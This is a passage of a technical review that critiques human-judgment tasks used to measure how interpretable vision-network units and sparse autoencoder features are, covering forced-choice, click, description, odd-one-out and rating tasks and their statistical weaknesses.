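Accuracy dropped slightly on average, but it dropped much more in the deepest block of ResNet-50 and changed little in the other blocks. Units in the deepest block tend to respond to content that belongs to particular categories, so recognizing the category should help most there.

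The statistical tests did not find a significant difference between the two experiments, but they were not very precise. One test compared matching's effect on units with its effect on directions in the network's activations, and gave p = 0.13. For a unit that people would otherwise get right 80% of the time, the margin of error for the additional effect runs from a gain of about 2 percentage points to a loss of more than 20.

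The quality of the matching also varied. The trials were spread unevenly over the levels of WordNet, and a match between broad categories may not remove much of the shortcut. For example, if the references are sparrows and the wrong query is an ostrich, both are birds, but they are easy to tell apart. The results suggest that category matching helps with some deep units, but they don't show how much a stricter control would lower the average.

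### Controlling for appearance

Matching the categories leaves colours and textures free to vary. Two photographs of the same breed of dog can have different backgrounds or lighting, and participants could use either to choose. None of the experiments with whole photographs controlled for this, but a researcher could do so with a similarity measure such as DreamSim:

1. Among the photographs that activate the unit least, find the one that most resembles the maximal references, and use it as the wrong query.
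2. Among the photographs that activate the unit strongly, choose a correct query that resembles the references no more than the wrong query does.

For the feather unit, the wrong query might show a green lizard on a leaf and the correct one might show a feathered headdress in a museum. Someone who only compared the overall look of the pictures would do no better than guessing, and might do worse. A score well above 50% would be good evidence that people had noticed something more specific.

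A low score would be harder to interpret. The search tends to select unusual photographs, including some that activate the unit for reasons nobody could see, so even someone who understood the unit's main feature might get these wrong. For a unit that responds to overall colour, the search might find very few suitable pairs, because a photograph that looks like the references would usually activate the unit too. Researchers should therefore report both how many pairs they found and how people scored on them.

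The occlusion task comes closest to controlling for overall resemblance, because its two queries look almost equally like the references. References helped people only a little in that task, as one would expect if people normally rely on resemblance, but the task was also hard for other reasons.

Researchers could also test this with existing answers. The published data from the study of nine networks include the pictures and about 76,000 usable answers. If the program picks the wrong query in a tenth of the trials, for example, that leaves about 7,600 answers to examine. People would get most of these trials wrong if they compare pictures as the program does, but most of them right if they have found the right feature. Accuracy near 50% would leave the question open, because DreamSim is an imperfect measure of what people find similar.

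### Units that do detect colour or texture

One reply to the criticism is that matching colours or textures is sometimes the right way to do the task. If a unit responds to yellow and black, a participant who looks for yellow and black has understood it. This is a shortcut only if we assume that a unit must detect objects to be worth understanding.

Many units in the lower layers respond to colour or texture, and participants who match images by those features can be right about what drives them. But the score does not show which units these are. A participant might use the same green background to answer a trial about a colour unit and a trial about a bird unit, and would be right about what drives the unit only in the first case. Even for a colour unit, the ordinary trials may not distinguish "yellow and black" from "yellow" or "black stripes".

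If people succeeded only by matching colours and textures, they should do best in the lower layers, where units detect these features. In Experiment I, however, accuracy had no clear trend with depth, and the lowest layer was slightly harder than most. The program's scores for 835 networks do not fit this explanation well either, since on average they start high, fall over the first fifth of the layers, and then rise steadily until the last tenth. So people and the program can both do well in layers whose units respond to more complex content. Colour may still help them there, because photographs of the same kind of object often share colours and backgrounds.

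### Labels in the occlusion experiment

The reference photographs in the 2021 occlusion experiment also rarely had the same ImageNet label as the query, which is evidence against the idea that people were matching by narrow category.

This evidence is hard to apply to the standard task. In the occlusion task, both queries show the same object, so people cannot use its category to choose between them. The category can only suggest which part of the picture to look at. In the standard task, the queries usually show different things, and a broad category such as "bird" may be enough to choose between them.

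The labels also don't record colour or texture. Photographs of a frog, a cucumber and a golf course have different labels but are all green. If a unit's references seldom share a label, they must have something else in common, and for some units this will be a colour or texture. Low label overlap therefore makes it less likely that people can succeed by matching categories, but no less likely that they can succeed by matching colours and textures.

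### Resemblance as a sign of interpretability

The most direct reply is that the task does measure resemblance, but that resemblance is part of what makes a unit interpretable. *Local vs distributed representations* takes this position and describes the score as a measure of visual coherence, since people can identify another member of a set more often when its images clearly belong together. Coherence should be highest when a unit represents a single pattern that people can recognize, so the study uses it as a proxy for interpretability.

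*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* gives a philosophical reason for a similar approach. Nobody has managed to list the necessary and sufficient conditions for belonging to many everyday categories, so it would be unreasonable to demand such a list for a unit. The study instead bases interpretability on how people judge the images.

Visual coherence is a good description of what the scores measure, and it is useful to know. If a polysemantic unit's references mix cat faces with the fronts of cars, they will look less coherent, and people will probably find the unit harder to summarize. This view also helps explain the program's success, because a similarity measure should predict coherence well.

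But the references for the feather unit are highly coherent whether people think it detects feathers, birds or green backgrounds. People can see that coherent pictures belong together without knowing which of the shared properties the unit detects.

A unit can also follow a simple rule even though its references look very different. Suppose a unit responds to lines that slope up to the right, and its maximal references show a staircase, a crane, a tilted glass and a mountain. Many people would miss the common element and score close to 50%, but they could probably predict the unit's responses quite well if someone told them the rule. A low score would then mean that people couldn't work out the rule from the pictures, even though the rule itself is easy to understand.

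## Do other tasks measure understanding better?

In an ordinary two-choice trial, three people can get the same score even if one thinks the feather unit detects feathers, another thinks it detects birds, and the third thinks it detects green backgrounds. Researchers have tried several other tasks, and the table compares them by how these three people would do on each. In this example, the unit does respond to feathers, and its top photographs all show birds against green backgrounds.

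| Task | "Feathers" | "Birds" | "Green backgrounds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two new pictures activates the unit more | Right | Right | Right |
| Pick the picture that doesn't belong with the others | Right | Right | Right |
| Say whether the unit is interpretable | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Click where the unit responds in a new picture | Right | Often right | Wrong |
| Describe the unit, scored by fit to the active parts of its top pictures | Good fit | Good fit | Poor fit |
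| Describe the unit, then predict its activation for new pictures | Accurate | Less accurate | Inaccurate |

Only the last task would clearly penalize someone for thinking of birds, and only if some of the new pictures showed feathers without a bird or a bird with few visible feathers.

Recent studies have mostly used these tasks on sparse autoencoder features instead of channels, so they have changed both the units and the way they test people's understanding of them.

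### Sparse autoencoder features

A unit can get a low score because the network represents concepts as combinations of units. Suppose that a cat raises channels A and B, while a car raises channels A and C. Channel A responds to both, so its top pictures have nothing in common. The network still represents cats and cars separately, as A + B and A + C, and people might easily understand each combination.

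A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to find such combinations. Let $x$ be the list of numbers that a layer outputs for one patch of an image. In the version that *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b,$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b$ are learned weights. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. Each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. For most of the models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, $x$ has 768 numbers and $z$ has 7,680, of which at most 38 can differ from zero for any patch.

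Nothing in this training involves people. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that an autoencoder can reconstruct $x$ from a few active features that people may not understand.

The features also depend partly on the random numbers at the start of training. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, researchers trained a second autoencoder for each model and checked whether each feature in the first had a match with a similar direction in the second (a cosine similarity above 0.5). They found a match for 84% of DINOv2's features but 50% of CLIP's. Leaving out the unmatched features changed a model's score on the click task, described below, by at most 3.3 points, so instability doesn't explain the differences between models. But a researcher who names a single feature can't assume that another training run would find it.

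### Neurons against learned directions

Colin and colleagues used the two-choice task to compare single neurons with learned directions. They found the directions with non-negative matrix factorization, an older method, so their results are only indirect evidence about sparse autoencoders. For each of 80 neurons in a network, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and recorded the activity of its whole layer in a table $A$. They then looked for an approximation

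$$A \approx Z D^{\top},$$

where the columns of $D$ are ten directions, $Z$ records how strongly each one is present, and neither table contains negative numbers. From the ten, they kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs.

Each participant judged either neurons or directions. Of the 481 people recruited, 392 passed the quality checks.

| Experiment | Neurons | Directions |
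|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary minimal references | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| ResNet-50, minimal references matched by category | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| VGG16, minimal references matched by category | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% |

People did significantly better with directions than with neurons in all three experiments. In both networks, accuracy with directions rose with layer depth (r = 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16), while the trend for neurons was weaker and not significant.

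The choice between neurons and directions also affects comparisons between networks. ResNet-50 and VGG16 scored about the same with neurons, but ResNet-50 was 3.6 points ahead with directions. The gap between the networks changed by 4.5 points, give or take 3 if the published margins of error are independent. The change is probably real for these units, though the margins don't account for which units were chosen.

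Some of the directions' advantage may come from how Colin and colleagues found them, because a method that looks for recurring patterns in 300 images will tend to pick out photographs that look alike. The pictures in the trials came from a set of 2,900 that included those 300, so people may have seen some of the photographs that defined the direction. A test with new photographs would show how much this overlap matters.

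A direction also covers only one of the patterns that a mixed neuron responds to. People could score 85% on the cat direction and still know nothing about why the neuron responds to cars.

### Clicking on the feature

In the click task from *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants study a synthetic image and nine photographs with their heatmaps, then click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph. The task has no second picture, so it avoids the problem found in the control experiment with middling photographs, where participants could answer by elimination.

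The researchers score the click against a heatmap of the new photograph. They make it with RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture many times to estimate which parts matter. Let $p$ be the fraction of pixels with a heatmap value no higher than the clicked one, and let $p_\mu$ be the same fraction for the heatmap's average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5\,\dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

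Suppose 70% of the pixels are below the average value. A click on a pixel at the 91st percentile scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.21/0.30 = 0.85$, and a click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25. Clicking on the strongest pixel always scores 1.

The researchers describe 0.5 as chance, but someone who clicks at random would usually score less. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile, so it scores 0.25 on average when it falls below $p_\mu$ and 0.75 when it falls above. The expected score is

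$$0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1-p_\mu) = 0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu,$$

which is 0.40 in the example. It equals 0.5 only when half of the pixels are below the average. If a feature is active in one small area, most pixels are below the average, so random clicks score lower. The chance level therefore still varies between features, although the formula was meant to prevent this.

A more serious problem is that people don't click at random. The researchers chose features that were among the three most important for the model's prediction on a given photograph, and such features probably often lie on the main object. Someone who ignored the references and clicked on the object could do fairly well. Similar simple strategies reached 63% in the 2021 occlusion task. Testing a group without references would show how well people do without them here, but *Capability ≠ Interpretability* doesn't report such a test.

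If one model's features lie on the main object more often than another's, people could score higher on it without understanding it better. Across the six models, scores were higher when features were active in smaller areas (ρ = 0.91). The researchers suggest that a small area gives people something definite to recognize, but it may also just make the answer easier to guess.

### A heatmap is an estimate

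RISE only estimates where a feature is active. To check how much this matters, the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The other four are foundation models, trained on larger collections for general use.

| Model | Score with RISE | Score with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
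| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

Every score fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped from second to fourth. The strongest point on an HSIC heatmap typically scored between 0.89 and 0.95 on the RISE heatmap, so the best place to click is largely the same under both methods. Their scores must differ more at the places where people actually clicked.

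People can know where a feature is active without knowing what it responds to, even with a perfect heatmap. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two features that are active in almost the same parts of almost the same photographs, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. A participant could click correctly for both without noticing the difference.

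### Describing the feature in words

In the other task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants see the same references, write a short description of the feature, and rate their confidence. Their confidence was a poor guide to which models they understood best. The researchers score the descriptions in two ways.

To calculate plausibility, or fit to the pictures, the researchers cut out a square of 96 by 96 pixels around the strongest point of the RISE heatmap in each of the nine photographs. They use CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, to turn the description and the squares into lists of numbers, $t$ and $v_1,\dots,v_9$, and calculate the average similarity:

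$$\text{plausibility} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\cos(t, v_i).$$

When the photographs are cropped, people score higher for describing the right part. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored the same with whole photographs, but the longer description scored higher with crops (0.29 against 0.26).

To measure agreement, the researchers use a language model to compare different people's descriptions of the same feature. They collected roughly three descriptions for each of about 300 features per model.

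A participant can get a high plausibility score by describing what the highlighted areas show, without knowing what the feature responds to. "Bird" may fit the squares for the feather unit nearly as well as "feathers", and the score doesn't test the label on pictures of birds that leave the unit inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues raised the same objection to tests that use only a unit's top photographs. Agreement between participants doesn't solve this problem, because they can all make the same mistake, such as calling a fur detector a "dog detector".

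The scores also depend on which model compares the words with the pictures. CLIP, which did the original scoring, is also one of the six models under test, so the researchers repeated the scoring with six other models. The two supervised models always ranked highest and SigLIP always ranked last, but the order of the other three changed. CLIP ranked third by its own scoring and fifth when BLIP, another model that links pictures and text, did the scoring. The raw scores also differ little. Median plausibility ranged from 0.253 to 0.274 across the six models, while descriptions paired with pictures of the wrong feature averaged 0.19.

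### Do the two tasks agree?

The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a shorter account of the click task, Colin, Oliver and Serre report that 228 people did the task.

Models with high click scores also tended to have high plausibility (r = 0.84, p = 0.036) and high agreement (r = 0.82, p = 0.046). The correlation between plausibility and agreement was 0.80 (p = 0.059). *Capability ≠ Interpretability* concludes that the tasks measure a stable property of the models and that either one may be enough in future studies.

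Six models are too few to support this conclusion. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.84 across six models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. Thousands of responses make each model's score more precise, but the sample is still six models. The tasks also share some errors, because people see the same references in both, and RISE determines which clicks are right in one and which parts of the photographs the descriptions should fit in the other.

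A correlation across models also doesn't show that people who can find a feature can describe it. The researchers give examples of features that people located accurately but described poorly, and of the reverse, so neither task can replace the other for studying individual features.

### Picking the odd one out

In an odd-one-out task, participants see three pictures and pick the one least like the other two. Psychologists use it to find out which objects people consider similar, as *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) describes. To test a unit, a researcher could show two pictures that strongly activate it and one that doesn't. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) traces a similar idea to a 2009 test of computer-generated topics, in which people looked for the word that didn't belong.

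Guessing helps less in an odd-one-out task, where chance is 33%, than in a two-choice task. If people either know the answer or guess, a score of 80% means that they know 70% of the answers in an odd-one-out task but 60% in a two-choice task. The odd-one-out task also needs no minimal references, so people can't use them for elimination.

But participants need to know even less about the unit than in the two-choice task. They only have to see that two pictures belong together, whether by colour, category or anything else the pictures share, so the score measures how coherent a unit's top pictures are.

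*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes an automated version in which similarity models replace people. It also proposes another test, cross-odd-one-out, to estimate how many distinct concepts a set of units covers. This would measure something that coherence scores miss. If all of an autoencoder's features responded to dogs, each could have a perfect coherence score, although together they would explain very little of the model.

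People can also judge coherence by comparing whole sets of pictures. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) showed 71 people the top pictures of two neurons and asked which set was more focused on one thing, to check an automatic score based on how similar a neuron's top pictures are. The majority answer matched the score on 79% of 1,000 questions, rising from 56% when the two neurons had nearly equal scores to 94% when their scores were far apart. People's judgments and the score therefore tend to agree about what looks coherent, but neither involves predicting anything about the neuron. The score also depends strongly on which model measures the similarity, according to *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026).

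### Yes, maybe or no

The simplest alternative is to ask people for direct ratings. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, raters answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" without knowing whether they were looking at a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature. The researchers rated 640 examples per layer, and 16 outsiders also gave ratings. Both groups rated features higher than neurons in every layer.

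Ratings are quick and don't require a suitable wrong answer for every question. They can also reveal features that people can understand only with effort. Ratings were lower in the middle layers, where the researchers found features for things like the space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. In a two-choice task, participants might answer questions about these features incorrectly.

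But higher ratings are only weak evidence that people could predict what the features do, because a rating can't be wrong. They show only that the features' pictures make more sense to people, which fits the two-choice results of Colin and colleagues.

### Describing, then predicting

In a study by Chiaburu and colleagues, sixteen people wrote down what they thought a feature responded to, then predicted its activation in different parts of new pictures on a scale from 0 to 2. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This test can show that a participant's idea is wrong even when their description fits the feature's top pictures.

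Most participants correctly identified the two features in the study as "branches" and "water", but they could not predict the activations accurately. Their predictions had average correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63 with the actual activations. The scale may be part of the difficulty, since people have to decide how much water counts as a 2. Two-choice tasks avoid this problem.

The correlation also can't be calculated for pictures in which the feature is inactive everywhere, because all the true values are the same. This was true of 6 of the 20 new pictures, so Chiaburu and colleagues had to analyse them separately, although these pictures are the most likely to expose a description that is too broad. Seven of the 16 people recognized that the feature was inactive in all or nearly all of them, and these people had written more detailed descriptions than the rest. The study tested only two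 features, so this result is suggestive at most, but a larger study of this kind could test whether people know when a feature should be absent.

### Forced choice in 2026

Researchers still use forced choice for sparse autoencoder features. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) used it to check whether features from different models match. Participants saw the top pictures of one feature and chose which of two other sets came from its supposed counterpart. When an automatic measure rated the features as well matched, the odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high as when it rated them as poorly matched. For example, if people were right 60% of the time about poorly matched features, they would be right about 69% of the time about well-matched ones.

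*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) still tested channels. Participants saw a set of 24 pictures from one end of a channel's range and chose which of two other sets, one from each end, matched it. Larger sets make a single odd photograph less likely to decide the answer, but people can still match them by any property the pictures share.

Gu and colleagues changed the queries instead. For each of 1,000 features, they chose five pairs of photographs that the vision model represents as very similar overall but differ strongly in the feature's activation, so overall resemblance is a poor guide to the answer. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can see images, answered the questions rather than people. The table shows its accuracy for features of DINOv3 on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and on ImageNet.

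| Explanation of the feature | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Pictures with high activation | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Pictures with high and low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus altered pictures | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Pictures with low activation helped much more on NABirds than on ImageNet. Every picture in NABirds shows a bird, so this is some evidence that low-activation pictures do more than let people eliminate an answer by category. They can also show which difference between similar birds matters. But people might use them differently from GPT-5.6-Terra.

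Gu and colleagues make the altered pictures by strengthening or weakening one feature in the model's representation of a photograph and using a decoder to turn the result back into an image. The top photographs for one feature showed birds with pale tails, so the feature could have represented the tail's colour, the tail's position or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that it represented colour.

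Such pictures could help people separate ideas that appear together in ordinary references, but so far the benefit is small. Adding them to pictures with high and low activation raised accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, but never by more than 1.8 points. They can also mislead people, because the alteration moved the feature's activation in the intended direction only 64% of the time.
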